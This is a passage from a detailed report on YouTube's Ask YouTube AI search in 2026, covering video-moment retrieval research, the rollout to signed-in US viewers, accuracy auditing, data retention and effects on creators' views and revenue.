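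In the second stage, Relay ranks the ten best videos again. A model that can interpret images writes notes on the people, objects and actions in each video, and a language model compares those notes with the query to produce the new ranking. The language model counts a contradiction between the notes and the query against a video, but it doesn't treat a detail left out of the notes as missing from the video. Relay then combines the new ranking with the one from the first stage.

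In the third stage, Relay finds the moment by showing the image model up to 120 frames from the top-ranked video, each labeled with its time. The model predicts when the moment starts and ends. For a long video, where those frames are far apart, Relay then shows the model more frames from around its first prediction.

Xu and colleagues tested Relay on three collections. The collection most like YouTube contained 4,866 YouTube videos of human activities, averaging about two minutes each. Relay ranked the right video first for 66.0% of queries and in the top ten for 87.6%, but it found both the right video and the right moment for only 22.4%.

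The last figure depends on a strict test. Relay passed only if its interval and the correct one overlapped for at least half of the total time they spanned together. If the correct moment ran from 60 to 100 seconds, choosing 70 to 110 would pass, because the overlap would be 30 seconds out of 50, or 60%. Choosing 80 to 120 would fail, with an overlap of 20 seconds out of 60.

People often fail this test too, because they disagree about where a moment begins and ends. On a sample of queries from the same collection of activity videos, a human annotator's interval was close enough to the official one to pass 35.1% of the time, compared with 30.0% for Relay. The exact end time also matters little on YouTube, where the viewer can keep watching. Choosing the wrong video is a bigger problem, and Relay did that for about a third of the queries. Ask YouTube shows several videos, so the viewer can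 try another if the first is a poor choice.

One of Relay's mistakes was on a query about a dryer. The first stage used the pictures and ranked the correct video first, but the image model's notes misidentified the dryer as a washing machine. The notes for another video mentioned a dryer, so the second stage moved that video into first place.

### Putting the pieces back together

The other system, *DiTraR* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Amini, 2026), is closer to what Albergotti described, because it also splits the query. It turns a sentence into as many as eight shorter phrases about the people, objects and actions. In the paper's example, a man in a black suit closes a door. A simple system could find the suit in one scene and the closing door in another, and wrongly treat the two as a match. DiTraR looks for evidence of all the phrases in or around the same stretch of video.

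In one of their tests, a version that used the whole sentence without splitting it found the right moment for 18.1% of queries. Splitting the sentence and looking for the phrases anywhere in the video lowered the figure to 17.1%, but requiring the phrases to appear together raised it to 20.7%. On a second set of queries, most of this improvement appeared only after the researchers limited how much the extra phrases could add to a video's score.

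The parent's question could cause a similar mistake. A family video might show a toddler on a balance bike first and an older sister pedaling later. It would match two of the smaller searches without showing how a child moves from a balance bike to a pedal bike. Ask YouTube therefore needs some way to check its clips against the whole question, but Google has not described one.

DiTraR can also use a language model to check the timed dialogue of about 13 candidate videos per query for the moment being sought. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues tested the system on 2,179 videos from six television shows. Averaging four versions of the search and adding the language model raised the share of queries with the right video in first place from 42.5% to 51.5%. Even with these additions, DiTraR located the moment correctly in fewer than half of the cases where it had chosen the right video.

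The language model helped mainly with queries about what people said, raising their success rate by 6.2 percentage points. The gain for purely visual queries was only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If YouTube relied on transcripts alone, it would probably do well with a bike instructor who explains each step and badly with one who demonstrates in silence.

YouTube is also much larger than these test collections. Albergotti reports that people have uploaded 20 billion videos to it, so examining every possible interval for every question would take too long. It makes more sense to use the existing search systems to produce a short list first, then look for moments only in those videos. His account is consistent with that order but doesn't confirm it.

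### Which clips can appear

According to YouTube's help page, the ranking system for Ask YouTube prioritizes relevance, engagement and quality, much as standard search does. It also identifies clips that "directly answer your question", which is a separate judgment because a good and popular video can contain a poor answer.

Engagement is the hardest of the three to interpret because YouTube has not disclosed whether it measures engagement for the clip or for the whole video. A well-known family channel might spend two minutes on pedaling in the middle of a forty-minute video, while a small channel makes a careful four-minute video about pedaling alone. The longer video may have much stronger viewing figures even if few people watched the part about pedaling. If YouTube measures engagement for the whole video, it could favor the family channel's clip over the small channel's better lesson.

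The chapters and titles that YouTube recommended to creators in July also help the software find a clip. In the bike example, a chapter called "First try with pedals" would give the software a written label and an exact starting time. If the video had a vague title and no chapters, the software would have neither, though it might still find the right part through a transcript. Labels can also mislead, since a creator can name a chapter after a lesson and spend most of it talking about something else.

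At least until the phone release in October, YouTube excluded playlists from answers, along with videos available only to Premium members. For example, a six-part series on first bikes could not appear as a single result, though its separate videos presumably could. YouTube gave no reason for either exclusion, but leaving out Premium videos does at least prevent answers from depending on clips that most viewers can't open.

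The search also couldn't find videos in a person's watch history when Albergotti wrote his article, although some people had asked it to. Emily Moxley of YouTube said there was "no technical reason" it couldn't, and that YouTube might add the ability.

AI-generated videos are eligible on the same terms as any others. Gong told Albergotti that YouTube aims to offer viewers what they want to see, "however it's created." This policy may do little harm when someone wants entertainment. But in a practical lesson, footage of a real child learning to pedal provides some evidence that the method works, which a generated scene that looks the same does not.

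### Headings and text

The software then arranges the clips on a page. The Decoder noted that the Apollo 11 answer in April had galleries sorted by topic. The parent might see headings such as "Choosing a first pedal bike", "Learning to pedal" and "How to stop", which are again illustrative. Google has not explained whether the system gives each of its smaller searches a heading or gathers all the clips first and then sorts them by subject.

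The language model then writes the text that links the clips. It might tell the parent, "Since your child can already balance, you can skip training wheels and practice pedaling on flat ground." This sentence connects the question to a video and also gives advice the parent could follow without watching anything.

"Connective tissue" therefore seems too modest a term for what the model writes. In April, Search Engine Journal received a summary paragraph and a table comparing two AI models, and both the paragraph and the table contained information of their own. The answer previews that YouTube began testing in October also combine "text advice" with timestamped key moments, according to Siddiqui. YouTube may have meant that the videos are the main attraction and that the AI doesn't replace them with its own video. Even so, viewers can get a fact wrong by trusting the text, as the mistake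 about the Steam Controller showed.

### Why answers are slow to load

YouTube attributes the delay to the variety of material the system analyzes, including current information from the web. The order of the steps probably adds to it. If Ask YouTube follows the sequence Albergotti described, it has to split the question before it can search, and it needs at least some results before it can write about them. Running the smaller searches at the same time shortens the wait, but the slowest one can still delay the page.

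DiTraR's four search models together took less than a tenth of a second per query to search all 2,179 videos. A language model then took another 0.48 seconds per query on average to read the transcripts, even though it read only a few videos each time. These figures suggest that reading transcripts can take much longer than searching for videos, but they don't predict YouTube's speed because they come from processing a large batch of queries on one powerful chip.

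A system can do part of this work in advance. Relay, for example, writes its notes on a video once and reuses them for other queries. YouTube could do the same for popular bike lessons, but has not said whether it does. It could not prepare in the same way for a question about this morning's news. YouTube says it is working to make responses faster.

### Where the text comes from

The April answers cited only YouTube videos, according to the post that SQ Magazine reproduced. YouTube's help page, however, says the search also draws on the web. Both can be correct, because a system can use a web page without linking to it. YouTube may also have changed the citations since April.

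Albergotti didn't mention the web in his outline of the process. He may have left it out to keep the explanation short, or the system may consult the web separately from the searches he described.

This makes some sentences hard for the reader to trace. Suppose the answer about bikes includes the sentence "Most three-year-olds need 12- or 14-inch wheels." It could come from the clip beside it, from a web page that the answer doesn't show, perhaps a bike shop's, or from patterns the model learned in training. The sentence looks the same in each case, but a parent might trust an experienced instructor more than a shop with bikes to sell.

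The sentence may still be true without a source. But if the nearest clip doesn't mention wheel sizes, the parent can usually check the claim faster with an ordinary web search, and can see who is making it. A manufacturer's size chart would answer this question better than another generated summary.

Looking in more than one place is the more useful of YouTube's two tips for checking answers. The other, rewording the question, may lead Ask YouTube to the same unseen page, so matching answers aren't independent confirmation. Conflicting answers are useful because at least one must be wrong or incomplete. Asking the search for a fact's source may help if it returns a link that supports the claim, but a language model can also generate a plausible source that it never used.

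In an answer, a table with links to its source videos is easier to check than a general introduction, which may combine several sources, making it harder to tell which one supports each statement.

### What Google has not disclosed

As of 2 September, YouTube's help pages still didn't explain how the system decides whether to make a video the main citation, make it a supporting one or leave it out, as Southern reported. They listed only the three general ranking criteria, without explaining how the system weighs them or why one of several good videos gets the largest place on the page.

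Google's public descriptions also leave these questions open:

- Which Gemini model writes the answers, and does the same model split the questions?
- How many smaller searches does the system run, and how does it preserve details from the original question?
- Does it choose a clip's starting time from chapters, speech, pictures or some combination of them? Google has announced its newer method of inspecting video, agentic video understanding, only for the watch page.
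- When does the system use the web, and when does it show the web pages it used?
- Why do some questions, such as the one about Apollo 11 conspiracy theories in April, produce an ordinary list of videos?

Outsiders could investigate some of this even if Google never publishes its ranking formula. For example, creators could add chapters to a randomly chosen half of several hundred existing videos and put the same questions to Ask YouTube before and after the change. Comparing the two halves could show how much chapters matter. A test on one video would show little, because its viewing figures and competitors would also change in the meantime.

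## July to October 2026: opening to all signed-in viewers, accuracy and data

YouTube widened access to Ask YouTube search over 14 weeks. It dropped the subscription requirement on computers on 6 July and announced the release on phones on 12 October. News reports differ on some of the steps in between, partly because YouTube announced the phone version twice.

### Computers, televisions and phones

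The July release on computers did not require a Premium membership or opting in, as the earlier test had, and it lowered the minimum age from 18 to 13. According to Search Engine Land's *Ask YouTube AI search experience expands to U.S. desktop users*, YouTube said more devices, languages and countries would follow "in the coming months".

YouTube had begun testing the search on televisions by 1 June, while it was still limited to Premium members. Android Authority's *YouTube for TVs is getting another dose of Gemini* (2026) reported that a small group could use it on smart TVs, game consoles and streaming devices. They could hold the microphone button on the remote and ask a question aloud, or type a few words and select Ask YouTube. The microphone button also worked while a video was playing. Android Authority presumed that this started a new search rather than opening the watch-page tool,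 which had reached televisions two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Ask YouTube search | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | Test begins on computers | US Premium members aged 18 or over who opted in |
| By 1 June | Test begins on televisions | A small group of US Premium members |
| 6 July | Release on computers | Signed-in US viewers aged 13 or over |
| By 12 August | First phone announcement | Signed-in US viewers aged 13 or over |
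| 12 October | Second phone announcement | US viewers on computers, phones and televisions |

On 13 October, Romero reported as if it were new that the search was no longer a Premium feature, though the change had reached computers three months earlier. YouTube's help page may have added to the confusion, since in late July it still described an experiment for Premium members who had opted in, while also mentioning that access was expanding.

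The change on televisions is harder to date. Albergotti wrote on 31 July that the television and phone versions were "coming soon", which suggests that the June test was still small. *YouTube expands access to its in-app AI chatbot* (Hutchinson, 2026), dated 12 August, reported that all signed-in US viewers aged 13 or over could use the search on computers, phones and televisions. YouTube therefore probably dropped the Premium requirement on televisions in July or August.

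The reports about phones seem to contradict each other. In August, McNeal listed phones among the devices that already had the search, but in October described them as a new platform for it. Access most likely spread gradually between the two announcements. YouTube made the first in a help-forum thread that it later used for the limited test of search previews, and the second on its company blog, where it presented the search as a finished feature. The number of phones that had the search in the meantime is unknown. Hutchinson also wrote that Premium members had used it on phones since April, but that is almost certainly a mistake, because the April test ran only on computers.

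### Who still cannot use it

People who are signed out and children under 13 can't use the search, so headlines about "all US users" overstate the release. YouTube has not ruled out adding the search to the YouTube Kids app and to supervised accounts, which let parents control what a younger user sees.

Ask YouTube search was also released only in English, although US viewers can ask the watch-page tool about a video in Spanish.

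YouTube had not extended the search to any other country by early December. Petrarca (2026), in *YouTube to Test Ask YouTube AI Feature Directly Within Shorts Player*, wrote in October that the company had not confirmed a release even for Canada. Canadians may still see an Ask YouTube button under a video, because the watch-page tool is available there. They can use it to ask questions about that video, but they have no such button in the search bar.

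The shared name can also make the search look more popular than the evidence shows. Petrarca reported Sundar Pichai's figure of more than 140 million people using Ask YouTube in June, but Pichai was referring to the watch-page tool. In June, the search was still a test for Premium members in one country.

### What people ask

Sandie Gong reported more learning and how-to questions. She also told Albergotti that people were "clearly sharing the full extent of their underlying intent". One how-to example in the article was repairing a specific model of garage door opener.

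Emily Moxley's favorite query came from someone who wanted glasses that would make a green pickleball stand out and darken everything around it. Moxley wasn't sure such glasses existed, but they do. Keyword search works best when a person knows what a thing is called, but this person could only describe what it should do. A language model can connect the description to the product's usual name and search for that.

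Gong did not say what she was comparing the new questions with. If she meant ordinary YouTube searches, some of the difference comes from the design. Viewers who press a button marked "Ask" already have a question in mind, and Hutchinson reported that in July YouTube encouraged them to try "longer, multi-layered questions". One of its examples was asking what a song's lyrics mean. The same viewers may still type two-word searches into the ordinary search bar.

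Her remarks also appeared less than four weeks after the search opened to people without Premium, and before its general release on phones. Most of the questions she had seen probably came from people on computers, many of them subscribers who had volunteered to try new features. Phone users may type shorter questions, while television viewers may speak longer ones because typing with a remote is slow.

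### A request to hide the button

During the Premium test, the Ask YouTube button appeared only for people who had opted in, and they could turn the experiment off. In July, people began seeing the button without opting in.

One viewer replied to YouTube's announcement, calling the feature useless and asking for a choice to opt in or out and a setting "to hide it from my search bar at the top because it's cluttering." PPC Land, which reported the exchange, found no answer to the request in the visible replies. Another commenter called the feature "a good move with AI", and most of the rest wrote about unrelated problems with their accounts. The thread doesn't show how many viewers want to turn the feature off.

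Viewers can still return to standard search, but the Ask YouTube button remains in the search bar. A setting to hide it would be technically easy for YouTube to add, though fewer people would then try the feature. The request for such a setting became more relevant in October, when the search preview test began showing some viewers generated text they hadn't asked for.

### Accuracy without an error rate

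YouTube's help page gives no error rate for Ask YouTube search. The April tests revealed the Steam Controller mistake but were too few to estimate an error rate.

An independent audit would not have to be enormous. Suppose that one answer in ten contains an error. To estimate that rate to within three percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, an auditor would need to check about 385 randomly chosen answers:

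1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 385

About 385 questions are enough for one overall figure, but an auditor who wanted equally precise figures for health questions and for home repairs would need about 385 of each. Choosing the questions would be harder, because only YouTube has a full record of what people ask.

The auditor would also have to decide what counts as an error. Imagine a system that gets 2% of its individual statements wrong, and whose answers contain 20 statements each. If the errors occur independently, the share of answers with at least one error is:

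1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The same system could therefore have an error rate of 2% or 33%, depending on whether the auditor counted statements or whole answers. The calculation also suggests that the long questions YouTube recommends are more likely to produce an answer containing a false statement, because a three-day itinerary contains more statements than a reply about one opening time.

Error rates for AI Overviews or AI Mode are only a partial guide to judging Ask YouTube search, and one reason is that the questions differ. An auditor who wants to mark answers clearly as right or wrong will favor questions with one agreed answer, such as a date or a name. Many YouTube questions have several good answers. For example, a method for teaching a child to ride a bike can be sound without being the best one for that child.

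Some errors are specific to video. A transcript may turn "fifteen" into "fifty", and the language model may then accurately copy the wrong number. Details that a presenter shows but doesn't say can also go missing.

Ask YouTube could also be more accurate than AI Overviews on subjects such as repairs or knitting stitches, where a video of someone doing the job may be a better source than most web pages. Its answers contain clips as well as text, and an error rate for written answers would not measure the quality of the clips. A clip may start in the wrong place even when the text is right, or be excellent when the text beside it is wrong.

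The closest comparison would be with AI Overviews that rely on YouTube videos, because their facts also come from video. Health questions would make a useful test, since doctors could check the text against medical guidelines and judge whether the cited videos were reliable. Any result would apply only to the questions and version tested. Google can change the model behind either product at any time, and the old figure might then be too high or too low.

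### Warnings and feedback

YouTube tells people not to rely on generated answers for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice, and to consult a professional instead. It also states that the answers do not represent its own views. For the watch-page tool, YouTube also warns that answers may sometimes be inaccurate or offensive, including about people.

These warnings are sensible, but the growth in how-to questions makes them hard to apply. Someone asking about a garage door opener may not think of the answer as professional advice, although the door is heavy and its springs can injure an amateur. Someone asking for stretches for a sore back may think of it as an exercise question, while a doctor might first want to know what is causing the pain.

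The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on an Ask YouTube search page are at the bottom of the whole response, so a thumbs-down without a comment doesn't show which sentence was wrong, or whether the viewer just found a video dull. A useful error report would include the false statement and a correction.

YouTube says that specially trained teams review the feedback, partly to meet legal requirements, and that it uses the feedback to improve its products and machine-learning systems. It doesn't promise a reply or a correction. Reporting a mistake may help later viewers, but people who have already read the answer probably won't learn that it was wrong.

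### Does a timestamped clip make checking easier?

A clip that starts at the right moment can make an answer much quicker to check. Suppose a viewer asks how to erase an old remote from a garage door opener, and the answer is to hold down a particular button for six seconds. If the clip opens with the presenter pressing that button, the viewer can see which button it is and confirm the instruction in less than a minute. A link to the start of a twenty-minute video would offer the same evidence, but far fewer people would look for it.

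The clip lets the viewer confirm only what the presenter said or did. If the presenter was wrong, an answer that matches the clip will be wrong too. The viewer also has to check that the opener in the video is the same model as the one on the ceiling.

A viewer who starts in the middle of a video can miss necessary information. Someone who begins at minute six won't hear what the presenter said in the first minute, which may have been that the instructions apply only to openers made after a certain year, or that the power must be off. Videos about tasks that could cause injury or damage are worth watching from the beginning, though doing so loses most of the time the timestamp saved.

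Timestamps are least useful when the clip doesn't contain the claim. The presenter may mention it elsewhere in the video, or the software may have taken it from another source, and the viewer can't tell which from watching the clip.

YouTube advises viewers to check important information in more than one place, which is harder on a television than on a computer. On a computer, a viewer can keep a second source open in another tab. Now that the search is available on televisions, some viewers will need to pick up a phone to compare a demonstration with, for example, the manufacturer's manual.

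Timestamps make it easier to check whether a video supports a sentence, but checking whether the sentence is true can require watching the rest of the video or consulting another source.

### What YouTube keeps

YouTube collects the questions people type into Ask YouTube, their feedback on the answers and other usage data. It uses this information to run and improve its products, including its machine-learning systems. Viewers can review and delete their past conversations in My Activity, the page where Google account holders manage their activity records.

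YouTube says that, after disconnecting each conversation from the person's Google Account, it may also have "human reviewers" (employees or contractors) read, annotate and process it. Automated tools remove personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. YouTube keeps the reviewed conversations separately for up to three years.

Those steps lower the risk but don't make every conversation anonymous. A question can identify someone without containing a phone number, for example by naming a small town, an employer and an unusual illness. YouTube asks people not to enter anything confidential or anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

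That advice is somewhat at odds with how the search works, because people get better answers by explaining more about themselves, and each explanation becomes part of the record. The question about section 400 of the Sphere, as Albergotti reported, began with "I'm afraid of heights", so it disclosed a fear as well as a travel plan. Follow-up questions can add the dates of the trip and the ages of the children.

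YouTube handles data from the watch-page tool in much the same way, except that it automatically deletes watch-page conversations connected to a Google Account after 45 days. In late July, its help page for the search listed no such period. Anyone who wants a search conversation removed can delete it in My Activity rather than assume it will expire.

The 45-day limit has an exception for conversations that reviewers have read. A conversation with the watch-page tool on 12 October would disappear from the user's account around 26 November. If a reviewer had read it, YouTube could keep a copy, disconnected from the account, until about October 2029. Because of that disconnection, deleting the conversation from the account probably doesn't remove the reviewed copy. The same is probably true of the search, though YouTube doesn't say so there.

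YouTube refers people who use the watch-page tool on a television, game console or streaming device to a separate setting for saving voice and audio activity. Viewers who ask questions aloud may want to check that setting as well as their conversation history.

Both tools are open to viewers aged 13 and over in the United States. The two help pages don't describe separate rules for reviewing or storing teenagers' conversations. A 14-year-old can ask the search about health or a problem at home, perhaps without knowing that a stranger might read the question.

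YouTube says it doesn't use conversations with either tool to show people ads. For the watch-page tool, it also promises to tell people clearly if this changes. For the search, the late-July help page limited the statement to "this experimental phase" and made no such promise. YouTube has since released the search to signed-in viewers across the United States, and it is unclear whether the company still considers it an experiment.

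The statement is also limited to the use of conversations to choose ads. It doesn't rule out an ad before a video that someone opens from an answer, and it doesn't mention the record of having watched that video. If someone asks about back pain and then watches three videos on it, the statement covers only the question.

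## July to October 2026: what creators may gain or lose

When YouTube dropped the Premium requirement on computers in July, it answered some of creators' questions about money. According to PPC Land, YouTube's FAQ described the search as "an additional path for viewers to discover your channel" that brings in "highly engaged users". Each featured video keeps its title and channel name. Views of "Shorts, videos, and previews" inside an answer count toward a channel's view totals and its eligibility for the Partner Program, "just like normal views".

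Ask YouTube could help some small channels. A parent who asks how to move a child from a balance bike to pedals may be shown a useful two-minute segment from a video that ranks too low in ordinary search to be noticed. But as PPC Land pointed out, the FAQ does not address whether people open fewer videos after reading an answer. It also says only that views will count, and a view on YouTube can count without earning any money.

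### What counts as a view

The "previews" in the FAQ are presumably the clips that play inside an answer when a viewer hovers over them. The search previews that YouTube began testing in October are generated answers, not clips. Seven weeks after publishing the FAQ, YouTube changed its definition of a view, so "normal views" has changed meaning since July.

Since 24 August, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame in every format. A view now includes a video that starts playing when a viewer rests the pointer on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). A thumbnail that nobody touches counts only as an impression. If the viewer clicks, or lets the video run past its first seconds, YouTube also records an "engaged view", its new name for what it used to call a view. YouTube did not say how many seconds the video must run to count as an engaged view.

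A viewer who rests the pointer on several clips while reading an answer may therefore add a view to each. On phones, which have no pointer, YouTube can already play videos silently as a person scrolls through ordinary search results, according to YouTube's *Use the inline player*. YouTube has not said whether clips in Ask YouTube answers behave the same way, but if they do, scrolling alone would add views.

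YouTube uses stricter counts to decide who qualifies to earn money. It says that creators still qualify through engaged views and that the Partner Program uses "qualified views". According to PPC Land's guide to YouTube's metrics, a Shorts view must be engaged to be qualified, and views of a video while it runs as an advertisement don't qualify. PPC Land also points out that YouTube's documents contradict each other. The August announcement applies engaged views to all formats, but a help-page glossary applies them only to Shorts and treats every view of a longer video as engaged. Under the glossary's definition, a half-second pause over a ten-minute video would be an engaged view. The announcement discusses this situation, so it is probably more reliable.

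The creator-economy newsletter *The YouTube Creator Teardown Continues* complained that "no one knows what a view means anymore" and reported that podcasters were unhappy with the change. The change also makes the public view count a poor guide to what Ask YouTube brings a channel. PPC Land noted that views from answers go into the same totals as all other views, so creators will struggle to measure its contribution unless YouTube also reports those views separately.

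### Qualifying for the Partner Program and getting paid

YouTube announced in August that it would double the Partner Program's main entry requirements for new applicants from 1 February 2027. Channels already in the program do not have to meet the higher requirements.

| Requirement | Now | From 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Long-form route | 4,000 public watch hours in 12 months | 8,000 qualified watch hours in 12 months |
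| Shorts route, instead of watch hours | 10 million public Shorts views in 90 days | 20 million qualified Shorts views in 90 days |
| To keep sharing revenue on Shorts after joining | No separate view requirement | 10 million qualified Shorts views in the last 90 days |

Members who fall below the last threshold will stay in the program and keep earning from long-form videos. YouTube says they will regain their Shorts revenue automatically if they pass 10 million views again. In the meantime, it plans bonuses for smaller channels.

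Counting toward eligibility matters little for channels already in the program, apart from the new Shorts requirement. Channels outside it need watch hours to qualify through long-form videos, but the FAQ mentions only views. Even if YouTube counts the time people spend on clips inside answers, a channel would need 720,000 views of 20 seconds each to reach 4,000 hours, and 1.44 million to reach 8,000.

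According to PPC Land, YouTube said in October 2025 that only intentional views of public Shorts in the Shorts Feed, the stream that viewers swipe through, counted toward the 10 million needed for the Shorts route. A Short inside an Ask YouTube answer is outside that feed. YouTube either relaxed the rule in its July FAQ or overlooked it.

Once a channel is in the program, its ad revenue depends on where people watch. YouTube's *Turn views into income* lists two places where creators share ad revenue, the watch page and the Shorts Feed. An Ask YouTube answer is neither, so a clip that plays inside one probably carries no ad and earns no ad revenue of its own. YouTube also reports "monetized playbacks", in which the viewer sees at least one ad, separately from views. Albergotti wrote that Ask YouTube views "count toward monetization", but did not explain whether that meant qualifying for the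 program or being paid for each view.

If the viewer clicks through to the watch page, the usual terms apply. Creators receive 55% of the net advertising revenue from long-form videos. For Shorts, YouTube pools the revenue from ads in the feed, divides the creators' part of the pool by each channel's share of engaged views in a country, and pays each channel 45% of its allocation. YouTube might count engaged views from Ask YouTube answers toward those shares. A Short could then earn money from an answer with no ad beside it, but that money would come from other creators' Shorts because the pool would be no larger.

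Creators earn from Premium members through subscription revenue instead of advertising. YouTube (2026) says it puts 30% of net Premium revenue into a pool for creators, or 60% for Premium Lite, a cheaper subscription with fewer benefits. It divides the pool according to members' watch time and views, then pays creators 55% of the amount allocated to long-form videos and 45% of the amount allocated to Shorts. Creators of long-form videos would therefore receive at most $1.65 of every $10 in net Premium revenue. Clips that members watch inside answers could add to a creator's share, but YouTube has not said whether it counts them.

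### The search preview test

The test that Siddiqui reported on 16 October puts an answer above the ordinary results without the viewer asking for one. It covers only a small group of signed-in US viewers who search in English on a computer.

YouTube said in its announcement that the preview may appear when a structured overview would add something to a list of videos, such as for open-ended, how-to and skill-based questions "without a single right answer." The preview shows a short mix of advice and clips. A viewer can select "Show more" to read the full answer and ask follow-up questions, or scroll down to the usual list.

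*YouTube tests AI replies in searches* (Hutchinson, 2026) described the test as adding AI replies to "all in-app search queries", which is broader than the YouTube wording it also quoted. A search for a singer's name or a channel's latest upload should still produce an ordinary list.

The kinds of question YouTube chose matter a great deal to creators of how-to videos, a staple of the site that many people find by searching when something breaks. A comedy channel that gets most of its audience from subscribers and recommendations has much less to lose. YouTube's announcement included no pictures, as Siddiqui noted, so it is hard to judge how far the preview pushes the first ordinary result down the screen. The company has not said whether it will release the preview more widely.

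### What critics and creators have said

Siddiqui objected that viewers may get what they need without opening a video. He argued that AI Overviews had come close to "killing off how-tos as a content format" for many websites, and that the same could happen to videos. He also complained that YouTube had not explained how it would compensate creators for answers that "practically steal their views". His employer, Android Authority, publishes how-to articles, so it knows the problem and also has a stake in the argument.

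The nearest thing to a reply from YouTube is Emily Moxley's remark in July, before the preview test, that Ask YouTube could not replace what creators supply. Albergotti himself said that people using it still watch creators' footage "rather than an AI-generated description". That is a reasonable defense of the clips, but a weaker one of the written answers. For the painted wall, the written advice might be to rub the mark gently with a damp sponge and a little dish soap, which most people could do without watching a video.

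Product reviewers may face a similar problem. In September, Southern (2026) reported in *YouTube Adds Shopping Features To Ask YouTube AI Search* that the search may organize review videos into a comparison table. Some reviewers earn a commission when viewers buy products tagged in their videos. If a shopper reads the table and buys elsewhere, the reviewer may earn nothing. But the table could also introduce the reviewer to shoppers who are ready to buy, and those who want to know why a product scored badly may open the video.

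Neither Siddiqui nor Albergotti quoted a creator on the feature, but Albergotti quoted Hank Green, a popular YouTube creator, on AI in general. "My gut says that people want to connect with people," Green said, adding that he doubted AI would be "that good at building audiences". His remark fits channels that people follow for the presenter better than it fits how-to videos, since someone trying to clean a wall before a landlord's inspection usually isn't looking for a connection.

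Albergotti reported that by the end of July, a "cottage industry" of guides had appeared on how to get videos into Ask YouTube answers.

### Evidence from web search

YouTube has published no figures on whether generated answers change how much people watch. Researchers have studied the equivalent question for AI Overviews, and most found that people clicked on fewer links.

*Pew Research Center's Google users are less likely to click on links (2025)* tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults, with their consent, in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared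 with 16% of visits to pages without one.

These figures are correlational, since Google decided which searches got a summary. It showed summaries more often for long searches and questions, and people might click less after such searches anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed Pew's data to account for the length and wording of each search and for differences between people, and still found fewer clicks when an AI Overview appeared. For simple searches, an AI Overview was associated with about half the odds of a click, and the gap was somewhat smaller for longer searches.

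Chapekis and colleagues still made no claim about cause, because searches can differ in ways they didn't measure. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so some participants may have seen a different page from the one in the data. Google dismissed Pew's 2025 findings, blaming "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

The often-quoted figure of 58% comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Its study, *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), compared 150,000 search terms that triggered an AI Overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that did not. The top result's click-through rate (the share of appearances that led to a click) had fallen from about 7.3% in December 2023 to 1.6% for terms with an AI Overview, and from 7.6% to 3.9% for terms without one.

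Law assumed that without AI Overviews, the first group would have declined in the same proportion as the second:

7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) ≈ 3.73%

The actual rate of 1.57% was 58% below that. The total fall since 2023 was larger, about 78%, but Law attributed only part of it to AI Overviews. The method corrects for changes that affected both groups equally, but not for changes that affected only the first, and Google may choose to show AI Overviews for exactly the searches that can be answered briefly. The 58% applies only to the page in first place, and Law's estimate for the page in tenth place was 19.4%.

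A randomized experiment can separate cause from coincidence much better. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. They randomly assigned each participant to see Google as usual, see it without AI Overviews, or go to AI Mode for every search. When the extension removed an overview, it moved the other results up, and most participants didn't notice the change.

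In the revised results, which PPC Land reported, people made 0.37 clicks on ordinary results per search when an AI Overview appeared and 0.62 when the extension hid it. AI Overviews reduced clicks by 39.8%, slightly more than the 38% in the April draft. With the overview, 73% of searches led to no outside website, compared with 54% without it. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that didn't trigger an overview, so the gap doesn't seem to come from differences between the people in each group.

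Participants who lost their AI Overviews were just as satisfied with Google as those who kept them. People who clicked despite an overview spent about as long on the pages they reached as people who clicked without one, and were just as likely to go straight back to Google. This is evidence against Google's claim that AI Overviews lead to "higher-quality clicks". YouTube has made a similar promise of "highly engaged users", which it could easily check with data it already has.

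The reduction came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, which is also where YouTube puts its search previews. The AI Mode group is the closer comparison for Ask YouTube search itself. Its members made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual. But many participants left this group or found ways around the redirection, so Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory. The group also had conversational answers forced on them for every search, whereas people who press the Ask YouTube button choose to get one.

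### How video differs from web pages

An AI Overview usually replaces a page of text with a shorter text. A written summary can't replace a video in the same way if the viewer needs to see something, like the view from the upper seats of the Sphere. This should protect such videos much better than those a summary can put into words.

Two studies of large websites suggest how AI search might affect creators. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia articles by about 15%. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) instead found an increase in activity on Reddit, a discussion site. It compared communities that AI Overviews could cite with communities for adult content, which Google's policies exclude. After AI Overviews expanded to more countries in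 August 2024, daily comments in the first group rose by 12.0% relative to the second.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the type of content. A summary can settle a factual question, so readers may not need the source. It can also make people curious about others' opinions and experiences, so they visit the site to read the whole discussion. Comments increased 2.3 times as much in communities that shared experiences as in those that dealt mainly with facts.

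Comments are an imperfect measure, because a site could gain commenters while losing readers who never post. Reddit is also unusual, since it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and AI Overviews cite it particularly often. Even so, the explanation fits YouTube fairly well. A creator whose ten-minute video shows which button resets a garage door opener could lose viewers if one sentence can name the button. A traveler who films a night on a sleeper train is safer, because a summary of the trip might persuade people to watch the video.

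In the Reddit study, most of the extra benefit to experience-based communities disappeared after Google introduced AI Mode. The same could happen to YouTube creators, because Ask YouTube is also conversational. People made curious by a static summary may satisfy that curiosity by asking follow-up questions before they open anything.

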